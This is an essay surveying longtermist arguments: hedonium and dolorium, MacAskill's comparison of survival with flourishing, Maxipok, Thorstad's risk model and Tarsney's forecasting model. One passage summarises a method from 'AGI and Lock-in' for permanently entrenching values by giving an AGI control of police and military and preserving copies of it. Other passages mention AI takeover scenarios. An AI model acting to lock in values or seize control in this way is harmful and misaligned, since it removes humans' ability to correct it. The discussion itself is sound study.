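Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz reach a more hopeful conclusion in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018) by asking what future people will want for others. Those wishes could be parallel to, or in agreement with, what we would want after careful reflection. They could be orthogonal, so that future people value things we regard as neutral, or anti-parallel, so that they see value exactly where we see harm. An AI that wants only paperclips has orthogonal goals, since it is not opposed to flourishing life. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that exact opposition is very unlikely because there are so many possible goals.

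We can't infer much about which goals are likely from the number of possible goals, just as we can't infer much about which cars General Motors will build from the number of possible cars. But there is also evidence about real people. Societies have rules against hurting others and hardly any against helping them. More people would like everyone to be happy than would like everyone to suffer.

Indifferent people can still do great harm. Conservationists don't want wild animals to suffer, but they want to preserve the habitats where animals do. Future people might also create vast numbers of "sentient tools", such as robots or simulated test subjects. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who use this term, think deliberately created happiness would probably outweigh any misery among these tools, because a mind built for bliss could produce far more feeling from the same resources than a tool could. The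 human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, only part of which supports conscious experience, and an even smaller part supports peak experiences.

Shulman had made a similar point in 2012 to the reader who feared that private digital paradises would contain suffering minds. He noted that the suffering wouldn't be optimised, because people who build a game want it to be entertaining and have no reason to make its characters suffer as intensely as possible. They might even use "perfect actor" programs that enjoy pretending to be in pain. He also expected people to offset such suffering with hedonium, using few resources.

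This reassurance depends on a large gap between optimised and ordinary minds. Suppose people turn 1% of resources into hedonium and use 50% to run tools that suffer. If a tool produces a thousandth as much suffering per joule as hedonium produces pleasure, total pleasure is twenty times total suffering. If a tool produces a tenth as much, total suffering is five times total pleasure. So people who doubt that the best use of a star is a thousand times better than an ordinary use should worry more about incidental suffering.

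Brauner and Grosse-Holz also modelled a future that extends today's world into space, with its humans, farmed animals and wild animals. The result was positive when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, and negative when they used the square root of that number, which gives small animals more influence. They say that either result could flip under different assumptions about other uncertain factors, so most of their optimism comes from the argument about goals. They conclude that space settlement has positive expected value on most views that add up welfare, though not on views that give strong priority to preventing harm. They think the good futures will probably contain more value than the bad ones contain harm, but they don't claim that most futures will be good.

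### Optimisation has two tails

If minds built for bliss matter far more than minds built for work, so do minds built for agony. A civilisation that knows how to make hedonium probably knows enough to make dolorium, and someone might do so out of sadism or revenge, or to carry out a threat. In a comment on Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Hedonic Treader suggested that hedonium and dolorium would tend to occur in the same futures. Wider concern for happiness makes both more likely, because if nobody powerful cares about happiness, nobody makes hedonium and threatening to make dolorium gains nothing.

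A small chance of deliberate harm can outweigh a great deal of incidental good. To see how, suppose that a joule of hedonium is worth 1 and a joule of dolorium −1, and that there are three possible futures:

- There is a 10% chance that people turn a tenth of all resources into hedonium and leave the rest unused.
- There is a 1% chance that they turn a tenth into dolorium and leave the rest unused.
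- There is an 89% chance that they make neither and use everything for ordinary purposes. Each unit of resources then yields 0.0003 of happiness and 0.0002 of suffering.

The table shows how much each future adds to the expected value when a unit of suffering counts 1, 10 or 100 times as much as a unit of happiness.

| Future | Weight 1 | Weight 10 | Weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonium (10%) | +0.0100 | +0.0100 | +0.0100 |
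| Dolorium (1%) | −0.0010 | −0.0100 | −0.1000 |
| Neither (89%) | +0.0001 | −0.0015 | −0.0175 |
| Total | +0.0091 | −0.0015 | −0.1075 |

If happiness and suffering count equally, the 1% chance of dolorium takes away about eleven times as much value as the 89% chance of an ordinary future adds. The total is still clearly positive because hedonium is ten times as likely as dolorium, but it becomes negative once suffering counts about nine times as much as happiness.

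The result depends heavily on these probabilities, which are invented. Nobody has good estimates of the chance of dolorium or of an ordinary future. If the chance of dolorium were one in ten thousand, and the chance of an ordinary future rose to make up the difference, the total would stay positive until suffering counted about 54 times as much as happiness. Most of the harm would then come from ordinary futures.

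### Are the extremes symmetrical?

Suffering could deserve a higher weight for two different reasons. A joule of energy might produce more pain than pleasure, which depends on future engineering. Or a given amount of pain might matter more morally than the same amount of pleasure, which engineering couldn't settle. Anthis mentions −1:1 and −100:1 as possible ratios between a unit of hedonium and a unit of dolorium, and either reason could lead to −100:1.

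Reducing Suffering's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* argues that for most of us, no emotional experience is worth enduring torture for the same length of time. That is good evidence about evolved brains, but not about artificial minds. Besides the severe harm injuries do, Brauner and Grosse-Holz list other evolutionary reasons for the imbalance, which they credit to Shulman. Animals escape pain as fast as they can and prolong pleasure, so pain has to be more intense to teach as much in less time. Boredom also limits pleasure, because an animal that enjoyed eating forever would never do anything else. Someone designing a mind for bliss could leave boredom out. Shulman told a sceptical reader that a person who had felt the extremes of both pleasure and pain would probably weigh them more evenly than people do now.

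But removing the limits on pleasure doesn't guarantee that it can become as intense as the worst pain. The Center for Reducing Suffering notes that if perfect contentment is the highest state there is, agony has no equally intense opposite.

Knutsson doubts that the question makes sense yet. He compares it to asking whether a joule can produce more units of fear than of pride, when nobody has said what a unit of either would be. He also points out that hedonium maximises the total amount of pleasure, so it could consist of a huge number of mild pleasures. Even if a joule produced equal amounts of pleasure and pain, the worst pain could be far more intense than the best pleasure. That would matter to anyone who thinks intense suffering deserves extra weight.

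On some views, no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. The 1% chance of dolorium would then make the future worse than none, however likely hedonium was. Views that cap the value of goods but not of bads can have a similar result.

### Sincere mistakes

People can also make the future terrible while trying to do good. Tomasik quotes Marshall Savage's *The Millennial Project* (1994), which urges humanity to bring life to sterile worlds and calls refusing "a crime of unutterable magnitude". If most wild animals have bad lives, a civilisation that took this advice could create misery around billions of stars. Selfish owners would do less damage because they would have little reason to put animals there.

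Even if these settlers count as optimising for goodness because they would stop on learning that the animals suffer, the animals suffer just as much until somebody discovers the mistake. Good motives therefore aren't enough. Confidence makes such mistakes more dangerous because people who feel sure have little reason to check.

Filling the universe with uniform bliss is a milder example, since it would be ideal on a hedonistic view and nearly worthless on a view that requires variety or friendship. If each view has a 50% chance of being right, the stakes are equal, and uniform bliss is worth 0.01 of the ideal on the second view, then producing it everywhere has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01, or about 0.51. If further reflection would raise the chance of choosing the right ideal to 90%, and the wrong one is still worth 0.01, waiting is worth about 0.90. Waiting is then better unless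 the delay loses more than about 44% of the resources. Settlement would take billions of years anyway, so a few thousand years of thought should lose far less.

Dividing the galaxies equally between the two ideals also gives about 0.51. On a linear view, this is no better on average than immediately choosing one ideal, but it avoids the risk of losing nearly everything. It also preserves both ways of life, so people can compare them and change their minds. That may be the better reason to prefer diversity to early maximisation.

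But diversity among thousands of groups also makes it more likely that at least one does something monstrous. If one group in a hundred makes dolorium and suffering counts a hundred times as much as happiness, the suffering it creates outweighs the happiness from all the others, even if they all make hedonium. Someone who gives suffering that much weight should want diversity only within limits that prevent extreme suffering. Tomasik proposes a bargain roughly like this, in which people worried about suffering let others settle space in return for strong safeguards. He thinks trying to stop settlement altogether would almost certainly fail and would turn people against the cause. He would rather encourage compromise and moral reflection, though he warns that someone may seize control and ignore everyone else's wishes.

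### Can later generations stop?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz use made-up numbers to test the hope that wiser descendants will call off space settlement if they find that it does more harm than good. They assume that the future's rulers are equally likely to be good or indifferent, and that the correct moral view is equally likely to be balanced or focused on preventing harm. The table shows the value of settling space in each case.

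| | Indifferent rulers | Good rulers |
|---|---|---|
| View focused on preventing harm | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced view | −5 | 100 |

The average is −3.75. If good rulers discovered that the harm-focused view was correct, they would stop, which would change −10 to 0 and raise the average to −1.25. But indifferent rulers, who would do more harm, would carry on, so the −100 would remain.

Anthis adds that the hope is circular, because the worry was that future people would choose badly. He also doubts that they could stop once self-replicating probes had spread through space. Shulman's idea of probes that obey later orders would help only if the people sending the orders wanted to stop. Anthis therefore wants humanity to make sure, before it settles the universe, that the future it would build is worth living in.

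## Does the claim make better futures a higher priority than survival?

People who want to improve the long-run future can try to raise humanity's chance of survival or to improve the futures in which it survives. MacAskill compares the two in the essay that opens Forethought's *Better Futures* series (2025). He defines "Surviving" as the probability that we get through this century without a near-total loss of value, and "Flourishing" as the expected value of the future if we do, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1.

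His illustrative figures, which are close to his own views, are 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing. Ending all risk to survival would raise the chance of surviving from 80% to 100%. Because a surviving future is worth 10% of the best feasible one, this would gain 2% of the best feasible value. Perfecting every surviving future would raise its worth from 10% to 100% while the chance of surviving stayed at 80%, which would gain 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising the worth of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as ending all risk to survival.

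If *S* stands for Surviving and *F* for Flourishing, the two gains are (1 − *S*) × *F* and *S* × (1 − *F*). The table keeps *S* at 80% and varies *F*.

| Value of surviving futures | Gain from ending all risk to survival | Gain from perfecting surviving futures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 79.2% | 396 |
| 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| 80% | 16% | 16% | 1 |
| 90% | 18% | 8% | 0.4 |

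So improving surviving futures is a larger problem than ensuring survival whenever *F* is lower than *S*. MacAskill calculates that it is almost 10,000 times as large when *S* is 99% and *F* is 1%.

Very large ratios are easy to misread. When *F* falls from 10% to 1%, the ratio grows elevenfold, mainly because survival is worth a tenth as much; the gain from perfecting surviving futures rises by only a tenth. If surviving futures were on average slightly worse than extinction, eliminating extinction risk would do harm and the ratio would be meaningless. In a supplement to the series, MacAskill and Philip Trammell simply assume that *F* is positive.

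### Is 36 too low, or the wrong kind of number?

Someone could argue that a ratio of 36 is far too low. In the toy model that multiplies five independent factors, the average future is worth about 5% of the best feasible one, which gives a ratio of about 78. But the future's value might depend on many more factors. With 67, the average product is below 10^−20, and work on better futures seems to matter astronomically more than survival.

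That overstates the result, because the best feasible future is worth less too. Even a very lucky civilisation won't do well on all 67 factors. The average future is worth about 0.3% of the 99.99th percentile future in the same model, and the ratio is about 1,200. The ratio is still large, but nobody knows how to count the factors in the model it comes from.

I think the better objection is that the ratio depends on what counts as solving the problem. Suppose we counted it as solved once surviving futures reached a fifth of the best feasible value. Solving it would then gain 8% instead of 72%, and the ratio would fall from 36 to 4 without any change in our beliefs about the world. The 99.99th percentile is a convenient standard, but nobody has a plan for reaching it, so the ratio of 36 compares two complete solutions, at least one of which is far out of reach.

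### What the next dollar does

The best use of a donor's next dollar depends on what share of each problem it would solve, as well as how large the problems are. On MacAskill's figures, a dollar would do more good spent on Flourishing than on Surviving if the share of the Flourishing problem it would solve is more than 1/36 of the share of the Surviving problem it would solve. Those shares depend on how hard each problem is and how much other people have already done about it.

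An EA Forum post, *Good v. Optimal Futures*, makes the same point with a simpler model. Ten billion people per century on Earth for a billion years comes to 10^17 people. Simulated minds at the rate Bostrom estimated for the Virgo Supercluster would come to 10^45 over the same time, so the post treats everything else as negligible. The value of the future is then roughly *p* × *q* × 10^45, where *p* is the chance that humanity reaches lasting safety and *q* is the chance that it then chooses the simulated minds. Adding a percentage point to the smaller of the two raises the expected value more. In the post's example, *p* is 50% and *q* is 1%, so work on *p* is worth choosing only if *p* is 50 times easier to raise. The post suggests that *q* is probably much harder to raise, so survival could still be the higher priority, but only because working on it would be the best way to make the optimal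 future likely.

MacAskill and Trammell think that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival. One reason is that most people already want to survive, while few feel similar urgency about the best use of distant galaxies. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed all of them. They spend far less than that now, but they might begin to spend that much as the dangers become obvious.

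Readers argued about this in the EA Forum's March 2025 debate, and *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025) collected the voters' comments. Derek Shiller wrote that everybody has reason to worry about extinction, whereas few people think about how to reach a worthwhile future. Another reader replied that nearly every political movement is trying to steer humanity somewhere better. Both can be right, because political movements rarely ask who should own the stars but devote a great deal to resisting dictatorship, which may matter as much for the quality of the future.

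It is easier to make progress on survival, however, and MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his view. A single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment, build bunkers or fund research on AI alignment without having to persuade a government. Rights for digital minds and rules for dividing up space need legislation, and often treaties. People with something to lose, such as owners of digital minds, may also resist these measures. Some of these questions will come up only after AI has become very capable, so early work may prove irrelevant, or later AI systems may quickly redo it.

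MacAskill and Trammell answer partly from experience. They were once very sceptical that anyone could do useful work on AI takeover, when there was almost nowhere to donate or apply for a job. Years of research and new organisations changed that. They think people could similarly start on early versions of the Flourishing problems, for instance by deciding who may mine asteroids, which could set a precedent for who may settle other star systems. This is encouraging, but it's only one example, and people are more likely to remember fields that grew than fields that didn't.

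They estimate that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than Surviving, which roughly cancels its greater neglectedness. Since they also put the scale of the Flourishing problem at about 100 times that of Surviving, multiplying the factors makes Flourishing about 100 times higher in priority. Yet they conclude only that it is at least roughly as high a priority. I think the caution is right, because two guesses that each span a factor of ten can't support a precise multiplier, but it means the conclusion rests more on their judgement than on the arithmetic.

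### Which worlds survival work saves

The calculation also treats survival and quality as independent, but MacAskill and Trammell argue that they aren't. A world that needs saving from catastrophe is probably badly run in other ways. In their example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and Flourishing at 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and Flourishing at 1%. The average risk is still 20% and average Flourishing is still 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they live in the badly run world, and the future they have saved is worth only 1.9% on average.

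In this example, ending all risk gains about 0.4% of the best feasible value, compared with 2% in the simple calculation. Perfecting the surviving futures gains about 70%, so the ratio of the second gain to the first rises from 36 to about 185.

The correlation could also run the other way. If computers can do far more with the same hardware than we now think, AI may become dangerous sooner, and a civilisation that survived could produce more value from each unit of computing. Survival would then be most at risk in the scenarios where it is most valuable. MacAskill and Trammell find this argument less convincing but call the matter debatable.

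They also consider who might replace us. If aliens would otherwise use half of the resources available to our descendants, and use them about as well as we would, part of what we achieve only displaces what the aliens would have achieved. Under MacAskill and Trammell's formula, Flourishing then falls from 10% to about 7.7%, and the ratio becomes 48.

### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, "Maxipok", that makes survival the priority. Under this rule, anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe either causes the premature extinction of the intelligent life that began on Earth, or drastically and permanently reduces what that life could achieve. A permanent world dictatorship could therefore qualify even if humanity survived.

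*Beyond Existential Risk* explains that the rule would be a good one if likely futures fell into two clusters, one near zero in value and the other very good, and nobody could bring about a future outside them. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. Improving a future within its cluster would then achieve little compared with moving it from the bad cluster to the good one. Bostrom himself wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if scenarios divide fairly sharply in this way, and that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the optimal track over time.

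To test the rule, MacAskill and Assadi split the impact of an action *x* into two parts. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if we avoid it, with the subscript *b* for a baseline in which the money or time goes to waste. The improvement in expected value is

(*Pₓ* − *P_b*) × *K_b* + *Pₓ* × (*Kₓ* − *K_b*).

The part before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, and the part after it is its trajectory impact.

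Suppose that terrorists will soon be able to make weapons that could kill everyone, and that a strong world government would cut this century's extinction risk from 1% to 0%. The same government would permanently entrench authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If we set the value of a future without the government at 1:

- The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01.
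- The trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05.
- The total is −0.04.

Following maxipok would mean forming the government, even though the future would be better without it. Forming it would be worthwhile only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

The example assumes that a permanent 5% loss is possible, which believers in Dichotomy deny. It shows what follows if intermediate futures exist, but the evidence that they do must come from elsewhere. Much of that evidence is the likelihood that different groups will divide up space and use their shares differently. One reader of *Against Maxipok*, the 2026 forum version of the argument, used the same premise to argue for prioritising survival. On this reader's view, if a vast number of groups divide space, the good and bad ones average out, so most surviving futures have about the same value and surviving until the division matters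 most. That seems right if the groups are numerous and independent, but it fails if a few governments or companies do the dividing, or if the groups all inherit the same mistake.

Other readers defended Maxipok. One pointed out that Bostrom had offered it only as a rule of thumb, which can't be false. To replace it, critics need a better rule that people can follow, not just an example where Maxipok fails. Another thought that Maxipok is easier for rivals to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values to make permanent, or even on how to choose them.

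These arguments defend Maxipok well as a guide for governments, but less well as a guide for a donor with a few million dollars, who can fund research on digital minds without China's agreement. *Against Maxipok*, a summary in Forethought's newsletter, adds that none of this makes preventing existential catastrophe less valuable in absolute terms.

### When failing to optimise is the catastrophe

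Extremity of the Best, the thesis that the best use of resources is far more valuable than almost all other likely uses, can support Bostrom's Maxipok rule, even though it might seem to favour better futures over survival. If only a civilisation that aims at the best achieves more than a sliver of the possible value, then likely futures fall into two clusters, and the near-worthless one includes every unoptimised future, however pleasant. A permanent failure to optimise would then be a drastic loss of potential, and so an existential catastrophe. Following Maxipok would then mean making optimisation more likely.

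This makes part of the disagreement a matter of definition. Someone might expect a 20% chance of extinction, a 72% chance of an unoptimised future worth 0.05% of the best feasible one, and an 8% chance of a future as good as the best feasible one. The table shows these beliefs under two definitions of catastrophe.

| | Only extinction counts | Unoptimised futures count too |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding catastrophe | 80% | 8% |
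| Average value if we avoid it | about 10% | 100% |
| Gain from ending all catastrophes | about 2% | about 92% |
| Gain from perfecting the other futures | about 72% | 0% |

Quality is 36 times as big a problem as survival under the narrow definition, while existential risk is the only problem under the broad one. But the choice of definition changes neither the person's expectations nor the good they could do by persuading a future government to look for the best use of its galaxies.

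MacAskill and Trammell's own definition of survival lies between these. They count a future as a failure to survive if something this century makes it almost certain that the future will be worth within 0.1 percentage points of extinction. On a linear view, a common-sense utopia confined forever to one star would be far inside that threshold, so it would count as a failure to survive even with a hundred billion happy inhabitants. They accept that their definition classifies some cases oddly, such as AI takeovers that leave a little value behind.

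One reply to *Against Maxipok* defends a weaker version of Dichotomy with a higher threshold. On this version, most things that could become permanent and predictably move us away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been, so they would count as existential catastrophes. The commenter allows exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't.

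Exceptions like that can matter a lot when the best use of resources is far better than the rest. Suppose 10% of resources would have gone to the best use, and other uses are worth almost nothing. If a permanent world government halves the share going to the best use, the future loses about half its value. Few people would call this an existential catastrophe, since half the value remains, yet the loss is ten times the 5% in MacAskill and Assadi's example. Changes in who controls the galaxies can therefore have very large effects without moving a future from one cluster to the other.

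Even with the verbal dispute set aside, people still have to choose between projects. Bunkers mostly help people survive, while legal protection for digital minds mostly improves the futures in which people do survive. Research on AI alignment may do both. The forum user jackva argued in *jackva's quick takes* that few projects predictably serve only one of these goals, so the debate had little practical point and would alienate people who find it strange to weigh extinction against anything. That is a fair objection for much AI work, but a donor choosing between bunkers and digital rights still has a real decision to make.

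### What if the danger never passes?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that reducing existential risk has astronomical value at all. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts from a model in which every century of human existence has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

*v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, the expected value of the future is only four times the value of one century, because humanity probably won't last long. At 0.1%, it is nearly a thousand times.

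If someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction *g* and leaves later risks unchanged, humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by *g* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and whatever follows, so the gain is *g* × *v*, whatever the initial risk. Even eliminating this century's risk would therefore add only *v*, the value of one extra century. A higher risk makes catastrophe more likely, but it also makes the future we would save shorter on average, and the two effects cancel.

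Thorstad's paper allows for value to grow as civilisation expands. If value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 centuries like ours when the risk is 20% a century, and about 50,000 when it is 0.2%. So survival work is astronomically valuable only for people who think the risk is low. Thorstad thinks pessimists have one good way to avoid this conclusion, which is to suppose that we live in a "time of perils", after which the risk falls to a very low level and stays there. He considers that hypothesis poorly supported.

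Ending this century's risk is worth far more if the risk later falls. Suppose it is 20% in this century and the next, then 0.01% per century. Ending this century's risk is then worth about 1,600 centuries, compared with one if the risk stayed at 20%.

Anyone who expects probes to fill billions of galaxies already assumes that the long-run risk of extinction is low, because a civilisation with a 20% chance of dying each century would almost certainly be gone before the probes got far. Settlement might reduce the risk, since few disasters could reach every star. But self-replicating weapons or hostile AI could also travel between stars, so distance alone doesn't guarantee safety.

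Thorstad's argument doesn't favour better futures over survival either. In his model with a 20% risk, making every future century 25% better is worth a quarter of 4*v*, or *v*, the same as ending this century's risk. Extinction would also end the good that a better institution does. MacAskill and Trammell treat the chance of surviving later centuries as a constant that multiplies the value of both kinds of work, so it drops out of their comparison. If Thorstad is right, both lose value compared with helping people who are alive now.

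### How the forum voted, and why

Voters in the March 2025 debate had to say where the next uncommitted worker or donor would do more good. The organisers' round-up, *Best of*, shows the final vote as a picture rather than a tally, and any average would be hard to interpret because people disagreed about what they were voting on. The question defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth, so an AI that killed every human but carried on would not have counted as extinction. William Kiely thought this definition completely changed the question's meaning and ignored it. Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted it, so he treated most work on the dangers of AI as an attempt to improve futures in which "we" survive. Given these different readings, two people who wanted to fund the same AI project could have voted for opposite sides.

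Several voters in Tremlett's thread chose survival because they doubted that anyone could deliberately improve the far future. One of them, Buck, thought improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable, which is close to MacAskill's own worry. On the other side, John Salter expected the far future to be bad on average, so that reducing extinction risk would only multiply the harm. Michael St. Jules saw no value in making sure that future beings exist for their own sake. But he thought that if they will exist in astronomical numbers, how well they live matters more than the billions of people an extinction would kill. His argument for quality doesn't depend on Extremity of the Best, or on any claim that empty galaxies are a waste.

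Tremlett voted for survival, partly because he was uneasy about shaping the future in any other way. Visions of the future that he would have found unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad to him today, while reducing extinction risk is good on most moral views. *Good v. Optimal Futures* makes the related point that people with slightly different ideals may work against each other if each promotes their own optimal future, whereas survival helps them all.

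MacAskill agrees that committing to a particular vision now would be a great mistake. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state of society in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions through careful reflection. People can work towards viatopia without knowing what optimonium is. The proposal addresses much of Tremlett's worry, because people with different ideals could all support it. But it favours people who are willing to reflect over those who are already certain, and who may not agree to it.

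## Do near-term and solar-system-scale concerns still matter?

Stein-Perlman wrote that considerations about our solar system or this century "miss the point". He could have meant that such things have little value in themselves compared with the galaxies, or that they have little influence on what happens to the galaxies. The first claim can be true even if the second is false.

On a linear view, the solar system itself accounts for almost none of the value the future could have, because even a perfect solar system would be only one of about 10^22 reachable star systems. But if a treaty signed this century moved 1% of distant resources from worthless uses to the best one, it would add as much value as 10^20 star systems put to their best use, even if its effects on Earth were too small to notice.

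Stein-Perlman seems to have meant only the first claim. He wrote of value "realized this century", and his suggestions for making optimonium more likely include stopping people from using AI to seize power, which is a task for this century. (If the difference humanity makes has a low cap, even the first claim is false, because one utopia around one star could supply most of the possible value.)

### How local events could affect distant resources

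Control of the first probes could depend on who controls the Sun's energy. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to light speed, to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Each could carry tiny robots and an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can) to build an industry on arrival. According to *How to make the future better*, a later essay in the same series, capturing unclaimed resources within the solar system could give a country or company a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth in sunlight, letting it outgrow its rivals without fighting them. So a dispute over who may build solar collectors near the Sun could greatly affect what happens in distant galaxies.

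Rules for allocating space could matter just as much. If stars belong to whoever reaches them first, the groups that are most powerful when settlement begins will get most of them. If governments auction the stars, the richest groups will. Owners might trade afterwards, but each would start with what they were first allocated. That allocation could last indefinitely if star systems are easy to defend. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives several reasons to think they are, including that it is hard to aim at a target light years away and that defenders could use dust clouds as shields.

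The first laws on digital minds might last because they could shape what the minds living under them want. Forethought expects most future beings to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences. If the law lets owners create contented servants, the servants will never campaign to change it. A dictator could likewise design a population that sincerely supports him, and would then hardly need police. MacAskill recalls Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, people could end it by ensuring that every new mind shares their opinions.

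Finally, whoever controls advanced AI when it arrives could use it to make their values permanent. MacAskill summarises a method from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman:

1. Train an AGI to understand a constitution and to make enforcing it its goal.
2. Put it in charge of the police and the army, or build police and military machines that obey the constitution.
3. Store copies of it in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
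4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that later versions haven't drifted.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain what the US Constitution means. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could inspect the other's machines.

The long-term future might be decided before any of this technology exists. A government that is secure for ten years could use that time to secure itself for another twenty, and then use those twenty to gain forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

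### Would the effects wash out?

Forethought's essay argues that what people arrange this century could last. Past rulers died, couldn't choose their successors' values, and faced new inventions and foreign enemies, but advanced technology could remove each of these sources of change. Rulers could live indefinitely, and once people had discovered nearly everything, no new invention would upset their plans. The usual objection is that empires, religions and constitutions have all changed or disappeared, so this century's arrangements will presumably fade too. The essay replies that past change doesn't rule out later stability, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles.

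A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* thought that the ability to redesign oneself and create new kinds of being would make society less stable. That could well be true at first. But if people keep trying to bring about lock-in, instability merely delays it. If the chance that somebody succeeds is 1% per decade, the chance that it happens within a thousand years is about 63%.

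The delay before lock-in still matters for anyone hoping to influence the outcome now. If values change many times before somebody fixes them, the values that last may have little to do with what anyone did this century. People today can therefore influence the outcome only if lock-in comes before the effects of their actions have faded.

MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. That would reduce the standard deviation by about 18%, so even on his view most of the uncertainty would remain in 2100. He doesn't derive the one-third estimate, and it depends on AGI arriving within our lifetimes and causing explosive technological progress. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, which is also a judgement rather than a calculation.

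People who expect other near-term events to have no lasting effect often make an exception for extinction. MacAskill argues that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50%. If both chances were 50%, the chance that our extinction would leave the region empty would be only 25%. Preventing extinction therefore mostly changes who uses the galaxies, and its value depends on whether we would use them better than our replacements.

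The exception also makes it harder to justify work on AI alignment. An AI that killed everyone would probably build its own civilisation, so Earth would still have a successor in space. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that someone who thinks only the survival of some such civilisation has lasting effects has no long-term reason to work on alignment. To justify that work, they must be able to predict that a future run by humans would be better than one run by the AI. But if they can predict that, it is hard to explain why they couldn't also predict anything about how different human institutions would compare.

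### Could anyone foresee them?

An effect can last for billions of years without anyone being able to tell in advance whether it will be good. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, experts' political forecasts became little better than chance about five years ahead. The blog post *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* borrows a more general argument from the philosopher Karl Popper, that nobody can predict history because it is shaped by knowledge and nobody can predict what people will discover. One reply is that astronomers and climate scientists make successful long-range predictions. This reply supports claims about whether star systems are easy to defend, which depend largely on physics, but gives much less support to claims about which constitution will produce good moral views.

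Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, built a model to test how much this kind of uncertainty matters. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. The benchmark is public health work in poor countries, which he estimates would produce 10,000 years of healthy life. The alternative slightly raises the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now. The expected value of that alternative is

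*p* × ∫ [*E* + *V* × *n*(*t*)] × e^(−*rt*) d*t*,

where *t* is the number of years after that first thousand. The other symbols mean:

- *p* is how much the money raises the chance that civilisation exists at the start.
- *E* is the value produced on Earth each year.
- *V* is the value produced each year around each settled star.
- *n*(*t*) is the number of stars settled by year *t*.
- *r* is the yearly rate of events that cancel the difference the money made.

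A cancelling event could be a later catastrophe that destroys the civilisation anyway, or the arrival of another civilisation where ours would have been missing. The term e^(−*rt*) is the chance that no such event has happened by time *t*.

Tarsney chose most of his numbers to be unfavourable to long-term work. To estimate *p*, he assumed that all of humanity's labour over a thousand years could raise the chance of survival by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so *p* is 2 × 10^−14. He also assumed that settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light and that an average star supports 300 million people.

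With these numbers, the long-term option is better only if *r* is below about 0.000135 per year, or one cancelling event every 7,400 years on average. The table shows the long-term option's expected value as a multiple of the benchmark.

| Average time between cancelling events | If people settle other stars | If people stay in the solar system |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
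| 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 million years | 47 million | 0.01 |

The assumption about *r* affects the result most. With settlement, making cancelling events ten times rarer can make the long-term option about ten thousand times better, because the difference lasts long enough to affect many more stars. Settlement matters almost as much. Without it, cancelling events must be more than 80 million years apart for the long-term option to be better. The result also rises in proportion to *p*, and almost in proportion to *V*. Tarsney considers a scenario in which computers around each star support 10^25 happy lives instead of 300 million, which alone would multiply the result by more than a quadrillion for most values of *r*.

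Because these possibilities are so extreme, small chances of them dominate the average. Suppose you give settlement one chance in a thousand. If it happens, you give one chance in a thousand to cancelling events being at least a million years apart, and one in a million to the computers. The long-term option then has more than 150 billion times the expected value of the benchmark, but almost all of that value comes from the one-in-a-trillion chance that all three hold. Tarsney concludes that the case for long-term work is robust if we maximise expected value, but may depend on giving decisive weight to tiny probabilities.

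His example is about survival, and he suspects that changes to values or institutions fade faster because later people can more easily undo them, or would have made them anyway. In this model, how long a change lasts matters far more than how large it is. If a reform made the later civilisation only 5% better, instead of determining whether it existed, and the money had the same chance of securing it, the threshold for *r* with settlement would fall only from 0.000135 to about 0.000064.

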